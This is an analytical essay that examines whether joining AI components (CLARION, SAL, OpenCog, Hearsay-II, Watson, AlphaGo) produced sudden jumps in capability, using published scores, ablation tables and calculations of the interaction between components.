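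Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996), in *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, put an agent in a small maze. It could sense only whether a wall, an opening or the goal was directly to its left, in front and to its right. It earned one point for reaching the goal and lost a tenth of a point for hitting a wall. The researchers trained the neural learner alone and eight versions of CLARION for 60 episodes each, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They counted the steps each trained system took to reach the goal, first with both levels and then with only one. Finally, they moved the systems to a larger maze without retraining them.

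The table shows the neural learner and two of the eight versions. In both versions, the agent used the rule level on 80% of steps if any rule applied. Fewer steps are better.

| Maze and system | Both levels | Neural level only | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maze, neural learner trained alone | – | 149.0 | – |
| First maze, rules left as extracted | 10.8 | 36.2 | 13.5 |
| First maze, rules later revised | 22.0 | 55.1 | 106.6 |
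| Larger maze, neural learner trained alone | – | 1,681.5 | – |
| Larger maze, rules left as extracted | 492.1 | 1,289.8 | 233.6 |
| Larger maze, rules later revised | 415.5 | 1,581.6 | 722.5 |

In the first maze, all eight versions did better with both levels than with either one alone, which Sun and colleagues call synergy. Training alongside the rules also improved the neural level. In the version with unrevised rules, the neural level took 36 steps when the researchers switched the rules off after training, compared with 149 for the network trained without rules. The rules probably led the agent to the goal more often, giving the network better experience to learn from.

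This second benefit didn't carry over to the larger maze. Averaged over the eight versions, the neural level alone took 1,686 steps there, almost exactly as many as the network that had trained without rules. The rules did transfer. In all four versions that left the rules unrevised, the rules alone beat the whole system, so adding the neural level made performance worse there, but the whole system beat the rules in the four versions that revised them. A fairly small design choice therefore decided whether joining the levels helped or hurt, which is a bit like the sensitivity to details that Goertzel and Loosemore worry about.

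Outperforming either part alone is a weaker condition than having a positive interaction. If two people can each dig six metres of ditch in a day, but together dig only seven because they get in each other's way, they have synergy in CLARION's sense. But their interaction is 7 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −5 metres.

CLARION's interaction can't be computed exactly, because the researchers didn't test an agent with neither trained level. Such an agent would wander more or less at random. Call the number of steps it would need x, and put a minus sign in front of every step count so that higher scores are better. For the best version in the first maze:

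I = −10.8 + 36.2 + 13.5 − x = 38.9 − x

In the best version, the interaction is positive only if a wandering agent would find the goal in fewer than 39 steps, or about 45 if one compares ratios of steps instead of differences. The neural learner alone averaged 256 steps an episode over its whole training, and presumably needed more at the start, so the interaction was almost certainly negative. Either level alone could achieve most of the improvement, and adding the second helped less than using it alone would have. The weaker versions are less clear. For one of them, the limits are 265 and 532 steps, so the interaction could be positive or negative.

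This calculation covers only the finished system. It can't measure how much the levels helped each other during training, because the rules came from the neural level's successes. An agent that started with only the top level would have had nothing to extract rules from.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger gain on a harder task, in which the agent steered an underwater vessel to a target through ten randomly placed mines before its fuel ran out. Over 500 training episodes, the neural learner alone succeeded 38 times (about 8%), while four versions of CLARION succeeded between 254 and 302 times (51% to 60%). This is the closest result to a jump in CLARION's record, and it came from joining the levels. But the count includes every training episode, so it measures how fast each system learned, and the neural learner might have caught up with more practice. CLARION was also compared only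 with its own bottom level, the neural learner, so the results can't show whether it was better than the best minefield program of its day.

Later CLARION work focused more on human learning. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) compared the model with people on the minefield task and found that the two matched in several respects. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) simulated an experiment in which people kept a sugar factory's output near a target by changing the size of its workforce. The model was on target in about 2.3 trials out of ten by itself and 4.1 after the researchers wrote a helpful rule into its top level. People improved from 2.0 to 4.0 when experimenters told them the same rule. Part of that gain must simply come from being given a useful rule.

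Slusarz and Sun also describe a human experiment in which more explicit thinking sometimes hurt performance. Participants chose how friendly to be toward a simulated person, with the goal of keeping that person "very friendly". Some were told to search for the underlying rule. They improved if the rule was easy, but if it was harder, they did worse than people who hadn't been given the instruction.

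### SAL and the task neither half could do

SAL, short for Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra, joined two finished architectures. Leabra, a neural model of the brain, can learn to recognise objects in images. ACT-R can organise a search lasting several minutes, but its visual module can't identify an object from raw pixels. Jilk and colleagues replaced the visual module in an existing ACT-R model of navigation with a Leabra network.

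The researchers demonstrated SAL, which combines ACT-R and Leabra, in the video game Unreal Tournament. An operator typed "find armor", and SAL went from room to room, looked at each object, recognised the armour and picked it up. The researchers had already trained the network on the possible types of object and had given SAL the positions of objects and navigation points in symbolic form. Neither ACT-R nor Leabra could have done the task alone, so the interaction between them is as large as it can be when measured by success on the task.

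The SAL demonstration seems to fit the pattern that the argument for jumps depends on, in which two components do together what neither can do alone. A camera and film fit it too, and nobody infers that joining them sets off rapid progress. The demonstration also has no earlier score to compare with, and Jilk and colleagues call the connection the simplest form of integration. Any sufficiently good object recogniser might have filled the same gap.

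When two targets appear in a rapid stream of letters, people often miss the second, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. In 2007 Niels Taatgen and colleagues linked the changing activity inside a Leabra neural network to an ACT-R model of control. The joined model reproduced the blink and two finer details that earlier symbolic and neural models had missed. One was that people miss the second target less often when they exert less control over their attention. This is good evidence that joining the two levels improved the explanation of a human weakness, but not that it increased capability.

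Jilk and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to combine neural and symbolic methods had often gone badly. A 1993 attempt to build ACT-R out of standard neural-network parts wasn't of practical use, although it led to helpful changes in ACT-R. They think many hybrids failed because their builders used both kinds of method for both perception and control, which diluted the strengths of each. They planned to use ACT-R for control and Leabra for representation, then let each shape the other's learning. If they are right, success depends on which part does which job, and a project could have all the necessary parts for years without getting much from them.

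### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog, Goertzel's own synergetic system, began as an open-source project in 2008. Its parts share the AtomSpace, a large network of facts, procedures and goals, each of which can be given numbers for its certainty and importance. A probabilistic logic engine draws conclusions from the network, MOSES learns small programs by a process resembling evolution, and an attention mechanism raises the importance of items that have recently been useful. The attention mechanism is supposed to limit how much the logic engine considers at once, while the engine's conclusions help determine which items the attention mechanism favors.

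The demonstrations were modest for such an ambitious design. OpenCog software controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation, characters in a world of blocks, and some behaviour of Hanson Robotics' humanoid robots. Researchers also used MOSES to look for patterns in genetic data, but they used it by itself, so this work did not test synergy. There seems to be no series of scores on a common test that would show OpenCog's ability rising sharply as its parts were combined.

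Its successor, Hyperon, is a complete rewrite with a new language, MeTTa, for programs that read and change the AtomSpace. Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET released an alpha version in 2024. In 2025 developers were still working on the foundations, including faster engines for running MeTTa programs, so at the start of 2026 Hyperon was mainly a platform for building an integrated mind. Because most of the integration had not yet been done, weak results at this stage are little evidence for or against Goertzel's theory.

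### Nine hundred projects and few common tests

These five are a small part of the field. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that about three hundred cognitive architectures exist. It reviews 84 of them, 49 of which were still active, and collects over 900 practical projects built with them. Symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, but most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids, so many teams have tried joining different kinds of components.

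Kotseruba and Tsotsos recorded what each architecture could perceive, remember, learn and do. They say that comparison is difficult because each project began from different assumptions and the field has no agreed theory of cognition. The field does have lists of desirable properties. Newell's includes flexible behaviour, real-time operation and a large knowledge base, while Sun's includes "synergistic interaction". A checklist can show that an architecture has gained an episodic memory, but it counts every new part equally, whether the part barely helps or transforms the whole system. If a jump had happened, this kind of evaluation would probably not have shown it.

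Another difficulty is that an architecture differs from the agents people build with it. Many agents use only some of the parts the architecture has in theory, and some have parts it lacks. Rosie, a Soar agent, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that isn't part of Soar. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that publications often don't give enough detail to tell which abilities come from the architecture and which a programmer added for a particular task. When such an agent does well, it is hard to know whether integration is the reason.

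*Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model* (Sun and Naveh, 2004) provides a rare comparison of several systems on one task. Groups of simulated workers classified aircraft, for example as hostile, under four arrangements of teams, managers and information. People were right between 47% and 57% of the time, depending on the arrangement. CLARION agents scored between 45% and 59%, and a Soar-based system between 53% and 73%. A much simpler program, whose agents followed a standard procedure, scored between 82% and 85%.

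Even when architectures did share a task, the highest score wasn't necessarily the aim. Sun and Naveh were trying to match people, and by that standard CLARION did best. It was about 3 percentage points away from the human score on average, compared with about 12 for the Soar-based system. Their results are therefore weaker support than they first seem for Goertzel and Wigmore's prediction that special-purpose programs will beat unfinished general ones.

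Without common tests, nobody can rule out a system jump in one of those 900 projects. A team might have connected the last part of its robot, seen it improve greatly within a week and reported only that it now worked. A large frontier jump would have been harder to miss. If an integrated architecture had suddenly become the best way to recognise speech, translate or play games, people outside the field would have adopted it, as they did deep learning. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left the deep learning work at DeepMind and Facebook out of their survey because it mainly solved practical problems and wasn't a unified model of intelligence. Much of the most visible progress in AI in the years just before 2016 came from work they had excluded.

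### Whether anyone really tried

Defenders of the idea reply that nobody has ever finished such a system, and the evidence gives them some support. Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that implementing even a reduced set of abilities in one architecture is a substantial undertaking. They name only seven architectures in their survey as explicitly pursuing general intelligence, including Soar, ACT-R and Goertzel's own design, CogPrime. SAL's first demonstration swapped one module for another. Leabra's designers had proposed a brain model with three large systems, but by 2008 they hadn't yet built it as a single large simulation. Small academic groups did much of this work, with far less money than companies later spent on training language models.

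How strongly the record counts against jumps depends heavily on how many of the projects were serious attempts. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5% chance of producing an obvious jump. If all 84 architectures were serious and independent attempts, the chance of seeing no jump would be about 1%, so a record without one would be strong evidence that the 5% is too high. If only the seven were serious, the chance would be about 70%, and the same record would be very weak evidence. The attempts also shared many ideas, which weakens the evidence further.

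The reply is hard to reconcile with Goertzel and Wigmore's picture of a system that can hardly do anything until most of its parts are in place, because incomplete architectures did useful work. Jilk and colleagues list ACT-R models that drove simulated cars, manoeuvred aircraft and controlled opponents in military simulations, as well as ACT-R tutoring systems for high school mathematics. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) gives a similar list that includes Soar in robots and military simulations. A defender can answer, correctly, that programmers filled the gaps by writing much of the knowledge for each task by hand. But gradualists give the same explanation for why partial systems are usually worth having.

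The complaint about money is harder to assess. If an architecture needs every part before it works, its builders can't show useful results halfway, so they will struggle to raise funds unless they find a funder willing to wait. Poor funding is therefore to be expected if the theory is right, though it also serves as an excuse for the theory. Deep learning was poorly funded for years too, but its researchers could show steadily better results on speech and images before companies spent heavily on it. The historical record gives little reason to expect a jump from adding one more module to an existing architecture, but it doesn't show what a finished architecture would do.

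### Language models as a new part

Cognitive architectures had always lacked a broad store of everyday knowledge, and language models supply one without anyone having to write it down as rules. Architecture researchers have started using them for this. *NL2GenSym* has language models turn ordinary descriptions of a problem into rules for Soar. Soar can then run the rules, and a person or a program can detect when one fails because it is in the wrong form or leads nowhere. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines language models as translators for models in both architectures.

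*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* uses the older designs to describe scaffolds, with the language model at the centre and working, episodic, semantic and procedural memories around it. A decision loop proposes actions, evaluates them and carries one out, much as Soar's does. This framework gives builders a list of parts to consider and a vocabulary for comparing their systems. It doesn't show that combining the parts will produce a sudden jump in capability, and Soar has had most of them for well over a decade.

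A new hybrid of this kind will also make it harder to tell which component caused an improvement. Language models have improved very quickly without Soar, so a Soar agent that uses one should improve each time someone installs a newer model. To show that the architecture mattered, researchers would have to run the same language model with and without it, and also run the architecture with rules written by people. The result of that last test is already known for the water jug problem. People could write rules that solved it long before language models existed, so a language model can mainly save them the work of writing those rules.

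## Two integration projects with published scores: Hearsay-II and Watson

Few of the architecture projects published scores from before and after they joined their parts, but two projects with narrower goals did. Hearsay-II, a 1970s system from Carnegie-Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of documents. IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both combined many separately written programs, and both improved greatly in a short time.

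### One sentence on the blackboard

In 1971 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a five-year programme on speech understanding. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists its targets: by 1976 a system should handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of sentences. The planners gave this only a "moderate chance of success". Carnegie-Mellon's first attempt, Hearsay-I, had handled a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words.

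Hearsay-II divided the work among programs called knowledge sources. One grouped sounds into syllables, another looked up words containing those syllables, and others applied the grammar. The programs communicated by writing guesses on a shared blackboard rather than calling one another. Each guess had a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and a new guess could trigger any program that could use it. A scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one first.

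Erman and colleagues describe how the system processed a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first program cut the recording into short segments and compared each with 98 speech sounds. The next programs turned the segments into syllables and the syllables into 90 possible words. Only four of the 90 were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another program then searched for neighbouring words that the grammar allowed in sequence. It proposed "are" at the start (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

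From then on, the system alternated between using the grammar to predict words and checking them against the recording. The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and the check ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the name of one of the project's leaders, had the highest rating at 85, while the correct word, "any", got only 65. The scheduler put both aside and turned to the end of the sentence, where "Feigenbaum" was the best match before "and Feldman". The system then added "by" before "Feigenbaum" and "any" before "by". Since "any" was also the last word of the fragment "are any", the system could merge the two fragments into a complete sentence. It took ten more steps to test rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better, and produced a request to narrow the current list to papers by the two authors.

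Based on sound alone, the system would have ranked "Reddy" above "any". It used words from the other end of the sentence to correct the mistake. This is a small, clear example of Goertzel's cognitive synergy.

### From 10% to 85% in eight months

The first complete set of knowledge sources, C1, ran in January 1976. Erman and Lesser (1978) report in *Hearsay-II* that C1 got 10% of sentences right with a 250-word vocabulary. The second set, C2, was ready in September and got 85% right with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, while using less computing.

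The 85% needs careful interpretation because the published figures for C2 differ. Some are the percentage of sentences for which the system produced the correct database query, and others are the percentage in which it got every word right.

| Test | Test sentences | Meaning right | Every word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, January 1976, 250 words | not given | – | about 10% |
| C2, September 1976, 1,011 words | 22 | 90% | 73% |
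| C2, end of 1976, 1,011 words | 23 | 91% | 81% |

Erman and Lesser don't specify which standard the 85% refers to. The January figure seems to require every word to be right, so the fairest comparison is probably between 10% and 73%. The 73% represents 16 of 22 sentences, all from one speaker. With so few sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 89%, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Even the low end, though, is five times the January score, on a vocabulary four times as large. In a separate test of the later system with 250 words and its simplest grammar, Erman and colleagues found errors of meaning in two of 34 sentences (5.9%).

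C1 was already a complete system. It had programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, and others that checked predicted words against the recording, but it still failed on about nine sentences in ten. So the system did not suddenly start working when its builders connected the last part.

Almost all the knowledge sources in C2 were new, and the team wrote and debugged them in about six months. In C1, programs at every level reacted to each other's guesses as they arrived, but C2 finished all the segments, then all the syllables and then a selection of words before the freer exchange began. The team had found that ratings at the lower levels were too unreliable to show which guesses to pursue. Even at the word level, the system's first guesses included only about 75% of the words spoken, and a correct guess ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 competing guesses.

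The programs also used the blackboard less. In C1, checking one predicted word could take 10 to 100 runs of the same program, with partial results going back to the blackboard each time, while C2 did the check in one run. An early version of the grammar program stored its unfinished analyses on the blackboard, and a later version that kept them in its own format was about 100 times faster. Speed could also affect accuracy, because the system had to stop and give its best guess when it ran out of its allotted time or memory.

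The designers improved Hearsay-II partly by making its parts interact less. They kept the exchange between parts only where the guesses were good enough to be useful. This is consistent with the idea that results depend sensitively on how the parts fit together, but not with the simpler idea that more mutual help is better.

C2 also had one important new part, a program that proposed short sequences of words as starting points. Erman and Lesser say it contributed significantly to C2's success. But they don't report C2's score without it, and so much else changed in the same months that nobody can tell how much of the gain it caused.

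It is also unclear how sudden the gain was. Erman and Lesser warn that treating C1 and C2 as fixed points can be misleading, because the team went through numerous versions in between, but they give no scores for those versions. Accuracy may have jumped when the team assembled the final set in August, or it may have risen a few points at a time from January. C1 may also have scored badly partly because it was new, since large programs often score low when they first run from end to end.

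### How much the control mattered

Two experiments changed the order of work while keeping the same knowledge. The first compared the usual scheduler with a version that ran every action the blackboard called for, in rounds. With the scheduler, the system had an error rate of 29%, against 48% without it, and took less than half the processing time. The second compared a search that could start from promising fragments anywhere in the sentence with one that started from single words at the beginning and worked to the right. Their error rates were 33% and 53%, respectively.

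Erman and colleagues caution that these experiments used different versions, vocabularies and test sentences from the main results, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable, but the ratios give a rough idea of scale. In each experiment, better control multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.3. The improvement from 10% to 73% multiplied them by about 24. Control clearly mattered, but it seems to explain only a modest part of that improvement, especially as C1 already had a scheduler that chose among waiting actions.

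The second experiment also gives some evidence that the new part and the new search order helped more together than either would have alone. Researchers elsewhere, at SRI and BBN, had found that starting in the middle of a sentence was worse than some ways of working from left to right. They had started from single words, and Hearsay-II did worse that way too. Starting in the middle helped only when the system had sequences of several words to start from, which were much more reliable.

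### HARPY, which joined the parts in advance

Carnegie-Mellon's second system in the DARPA programme, HARPY, used the same sound analysis and grammar as Hearsay-II, but it had no blackboard and no separate programs taking turns. Beforehand, a compiler turned the grammar into a network of words and replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations. It then adjusted the joins between words, because neighbouring words run together in speech. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every route through it was a possible sentence. When someone spoke, HARPY worked through the recording from left to right, keeping the routes with scores close to the best and dropping the others. It typically matched only about 3% of the nodes.

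On the same task, HARPY got the meaning wrong in 5% of sentences and Hearsay-II in 9%. HARPY needed 28 million computer instructions for each second of speech and Hearsay-II 85 million, about three times as many. The difference in computing is the firmer result, because Hearsay-II's 9% was two sentences out of 22, and one fewer mistake would have brought it level with HARPY.

Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, suggest three reasons for HARPY's accuracy:

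1. HARPY was so efficient that it could keep unpromising routes alive for longer. Hearsay-II had to discard guesses early and was more likely to throw away the right one.
2. Some of Hearsay-II's knowledge was weaker, particularly its rules for how words run together. They call this an accident of history, since Hearsay-II could have used HARPY's rules.
3. HARPY's builders had debugged and tuned it much more. Tests were cheaper to run, and they had settled its structure earlier, while Hearsay-II went through a massive reorganisation near the end.

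Only the first reason is mainly about the design. The other two suggest that Hearsay-II might have caught up with more work, although the third is partly a result of its design, because a slow system with many components is harder to tune.

HARPY also combined knowledge of sounds, pronunciation and grammar, so it isn't evidence that a single kind of knowledge was enough. But its builders combined that knowledge before the system ran, which worked at least as well as using separate programs to combine it during the search. Erman and colleagues expected HARPY's advantage to shrink on tasks with richer language, where it would be hard to fit every kind of knowledge into one network.

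Two other DARPA systems did much worse. BBN's system, HWIM, got the meaning wrong in 56% of sentences, and the System Development Corporation's system in 76%. Both had less restrictive grammars, which made their tasks harder. HWIM's overall structure was very similar to Hearsay-II's, so that structure did not guarantee a good score.

Hearsay-II therefore made a system jump but not a frontier jump. Its score rose enormously within eight months, but by the end of that period HARPY, a simpler system, was more accurate and needed much less computation. HARPY was also the only system that clearly met DARPA's targets, so the best result in the field was about what the planners had asked for, in the year they had set.

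### How Watson combined its scorers

*Jeopardy!* clues cover almost any subject, and many are puns or puzzles. Contestants lose money for wrong answers, so they need to know when not to answer. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) therefore measures both the share of clues a system attempts and its precision, the share of those attempts that are right. In nearly 2,000 past games, winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues, with a precision of 85% to 95%.

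The researchers had good reason to combine plain text search with searches of structured databases. In early tests, text search found more of the answers but gave little indication of which ones were right. Database search gave a better indication but could handle far fewer clues.

Watson's architecture, DeepQA, first searches its stored documents and databases for several hundred candidate answers. A quick check reduces these to about 100. The system then searches for evidence about each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scorers each judge one aspect of that evidence.

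One clue reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." A search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Two scorers, one that counts shared words and one that looks for matching stretches of text, give Ford and Nixon almost the same mark. A third compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence, and gives Nixon a higher mark because he received the pardon. Other scorers check dates, places, the reliability of the source or how well known the candidate is.

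A count of shared words and a probability are on different scales, so they would be hard to weigh by hand. The team ran Watson on old clues with known answers and used machine learning to train a model that weighted each score. The model ranked the candidates and estimated the chance that the top one was right. Watson used different models for different kinds of clue, since a score that helps with a plain factual question may be useless for a rhyme. The scorers included hand-written logical checks and a learned procedure made the final choice, so Watson was a hybrid system in a broad sense.

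In this design, no single scorer could rule out an answer. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, reports a story from David Ferrucci, who led the project, about trying a rule that could. Watson kept failing to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", so Ferrucci had the team add a rule that the answer must be one of the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, because the rule excluded Ramadan.

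### Watson's scores from 2007 to 2010

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT. A team of four had worked on it for six years, and it ranked among the top three to five in the question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of 500 clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, its precision was 47%. OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon, scored below 15%.

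The team first tried to improve on this by joining more parts. They spent many months programming methods from the research literature and fitting them into the standard sequence of analysing the question, searching and selecting an answer, but this had no significant effect on performance on *Jeopardy!* or TREC questions. The team adopted DeepQA in the last quarter of 2007. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) reports that the first full version, at the end of that year, also performed poorly.

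The team drew precision curves for seven versions of Watson between December 2007 and April 2010. These are the main published scores:

| Date | System | Right over all clues | Precision on the 70% of clues with most confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | PIQUANT, adapted | 13% | – |
| September 2008 | Watson | over 50% | – |
| End of 2008 | Watson | – | about 70% |
| 2010 | Watson | close to 67% | about 85% |

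By late 2010, according to Gianchandani's account of Ferrucci's talk, Watson was consistently performing at the level of past winners.

The fastest progress came early. The score over all clues rose by at least 37 points between the PIQUANT test and September 2008, and then by roughly 15 points over the next year and a half or more. Ferrucci describes a similar pattern in a later article for NASA's *ASK Magazine*, recalling that developing competing algorithms "gave us a big jump in capability", after which the improvements got smaller and smaller because the hardest problems were left. The 2010 paper mentions "some early jumps", followed by steady progress that had recently begun to slow. Neither account gives a date or a size for any jump. The versions on the team's chart are three to six months apart, so it can't show whether a gain took a week or three months.

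This is close to the opposite of the late jump that Goertzel expected. More than two years before its match, Watson was getting over half the clues right, and the team kept adding parts for most of that time.

### Whether the scorers depended on one another

Ferrucci and colleagues call ablations essential to the project, but their overview doesn't give how much performance fell when individual scorers were removed. They report that no single algorithm dominated, and that each one's effect changed as the team added others that overlapped with it. This suggests that many scorers were partial substitutes for one another, which fits the shrinking gains.

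The closest thing to a test of combining components came in 2008, when the team adapted Watson to TREC questions. Without adaptation, Watson got about 35% right. The team spent a few weeks adding selected parts of two older systems, PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, and retrained the ranking on TREC questions. Watson then scored above 60%, while each of the older systems had scored below 50% on its own. A gain of about 25 points in a few weeks is a respectable system jump.

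The interaction was probably still negative. Assuming scores of 60% for the combination, 35% for Watson alone and zero for having neither, the interaction would be positive only if the older system, PIQUANT, scored below 25% by itself. It had scored around 33% in TREC's own evaluations. This calculation is rough because the team borrowed only some of the older parts and retraining the ranking must account for some of the gain.

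### More people, more data and faster computers

Watson's progress looks sudden partly because its team did a lot of work in a short time, with far more resources than PIQUANT had. Ferrucci's team grew from about a dozen people to 25. Twenty people working for three years is 60 person-years, compared with 24 for PIQUANT. A team of four would have needed 15 years to do as much. The researchers also ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, or over 1,200 years on a single processor.

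The team also changed the data, collecting encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, then automatically adding relevant passages from the web. Better sources could raise the score without any change in how the parts worked together, because the scorers could only choose among answers that the search had found. At one stage the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, so the later steps could not get more than about 85% of clues right.

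Ferrucci and Brown describe a cycle in which the team sorted Watson's mistakes into types and estimated how much the overall score would rise if it eliminated each type. The team dropped ideas with too little to gain, then worked on algorithms, sources or both. This is a systematic way to find the weakest part early, so it should produce steady progress instead of a late jump. Because the parts and data were improving too, we can't tell from the scores of successive versions how much integration contributed.

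The best evidence that integration mattered is the team's failure in 2007. It had many of the published methods and months to work on them, but adding them to the standard sequence achieved almost nothing. Within a year of adopting DeepQA, the team had passed 50%. Much of the difference was probably due to having a framework that let researchers add a scorer, retrain the ranking and see the effect on the whole system. But the team changed nearly everything else at about the same time, including its measurements, its engineering practices and its workspace, moving from offices into a shared room.

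The starting score also makes the rise look larger. PIQUANT was designed for simpler questions, and Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that more adaptation would have improved its 13% score. Hardly anyone had tried to answer *Jeopardy!* clues by computer before, so there was no earlier trend to compare Watson with. Watson raised the best known score on these clues from under 15% to about 67%, but over roughly three years and with little competition.

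Speed made a more abrupt difference. At the end of 2008, Watson needed two hours on one processor to answer a clue, so it could not have won a game however accurate it was. Its calculations were easy to divide, and a specialist team spread them over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to three to five seconds. By the time of the 2010 paper, Watson was winning 64% of its practice games against former contestants. A chart of games won would have shown zero and then a steep rise, largely because IBM had added processors.

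## Game-playing systems that join neural networks to search

Neither the Watson team nor the Hearsay-II team published a full set of scores for its system with parts removed. Game programs are much easier to test this way, because a laboratory can play two versions against each other hundreds of times and count the wins. Ratings for game programs also go back decades.

### What an Elo rating measures

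The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player leads by d points, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 200-point Elo lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 76%. A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Players gain points when they score better than the formula predicts and lose them when they score worse.

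Every 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so Elo is a log-odds scale like the one in the calculator example, with no ceiling at 100%. Its zero is arbitrary, but adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the result of the interaction formula. Ratings can be compared only among players who have played each other or shared opponents, so a Go rating of 2900 can't be compared with a chess rating of 2900.

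### How AlphaGo divides the work

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves. By 2015 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo added two deep neural networks to this kind of search.

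The policy network, which suggests moves, learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It predicted the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. The value network, which estimates who will win, learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the policy network had played against itself. The random playouts use a cruder move predictor that is right only 24% of the time but chooses a move in two millionths of a second, compared with three thousandths of a second for the policy network.

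The tree search is the symbolic component that connects them. It repeatedly follows a path of moves from the current position. At each step, it adds a bonus to each move's average result from earlier visits and chooses the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. A 40% move with seven visits therefore gets the same bonus as a 5% move with none. When the path reaches a new position, the value network and a playout each estimate the outcome, and the search averages the two estimates. It then updates the averages along the path and starts again. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

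Improving one component didn't always improve the whole system. DeepMind's second policy network, improved through self-play, beat the first in more than 80% of games. But AlphaGo played better with the weaker network, presumably because the human players it imitated consider a wider range of promising moves. In another test, DeepMind used a larger policy network and averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, this version won 69% of games against the standard network. Inside AlphaGo it won only 5%, because each evaluation took about 12 times as long.

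### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo on one machine, with five seconds a move. Versions without the policy network used a simple pattern-based move predictor instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
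| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Four of these versions give the interaction between the two networks, with search and playouts present throughout:

I = 2890 − 2416 − 2077 + 1457 = −146

The value network adds 620 points to a version without the policy network but only 474 to a version with it, so the two networks are partly substitutes. The playouts and the policy network are complements when the value network is present throughout. Adding both gains 291 points more than the sum of their separate gains (2890 − 2177 − 2077 + 1655 = 291).

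Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in the tournament, had a rating of 1929. AlphaGo exceeded that rating with any two of its three additions, but not with only one. The versions with two were already record-breaking, which doesn't fit Goertzel and Wigmore's picture of a system that can hardly do anything until it is nearly complete.

Win rates against Crazy Stone alone give a very different impression. The policy network without search won 8% of its games, search with playouts but no policy network won 5%, and the two together won 98%. If a version with neither would have won no games, the interaction is 98 − 8 − 5 + 0 = 85 percentage points, and the argument for sudden jumps depends on large interactions like this.

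In Elo, the same comparison gives 2416 − 1517 − 1457 + x, or x − 558, where x is the unknown rating of a player that follows simple patterns and never looks ahead. The interaction is positive only if x is above 558, which seems unlikely because such a player would be clearly stronger than GnuGo, an older search program rated 431. Each part multiplied the odds of winning by a large factor, and together they happened to be enough for AlphaGo to overtake its best rival, Crazy Stone. The 85 points are mostly a result of Crazy Stone's rating.

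### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend in Go

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, the AI researcher Bart Selman called the program "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method". Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it broke the trend by at least a decade.

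AI Impacts' survey has no completed case study of Go that could settle whether programs improved suddenly. The closest substitute, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and took until 2017 to beat the best players.

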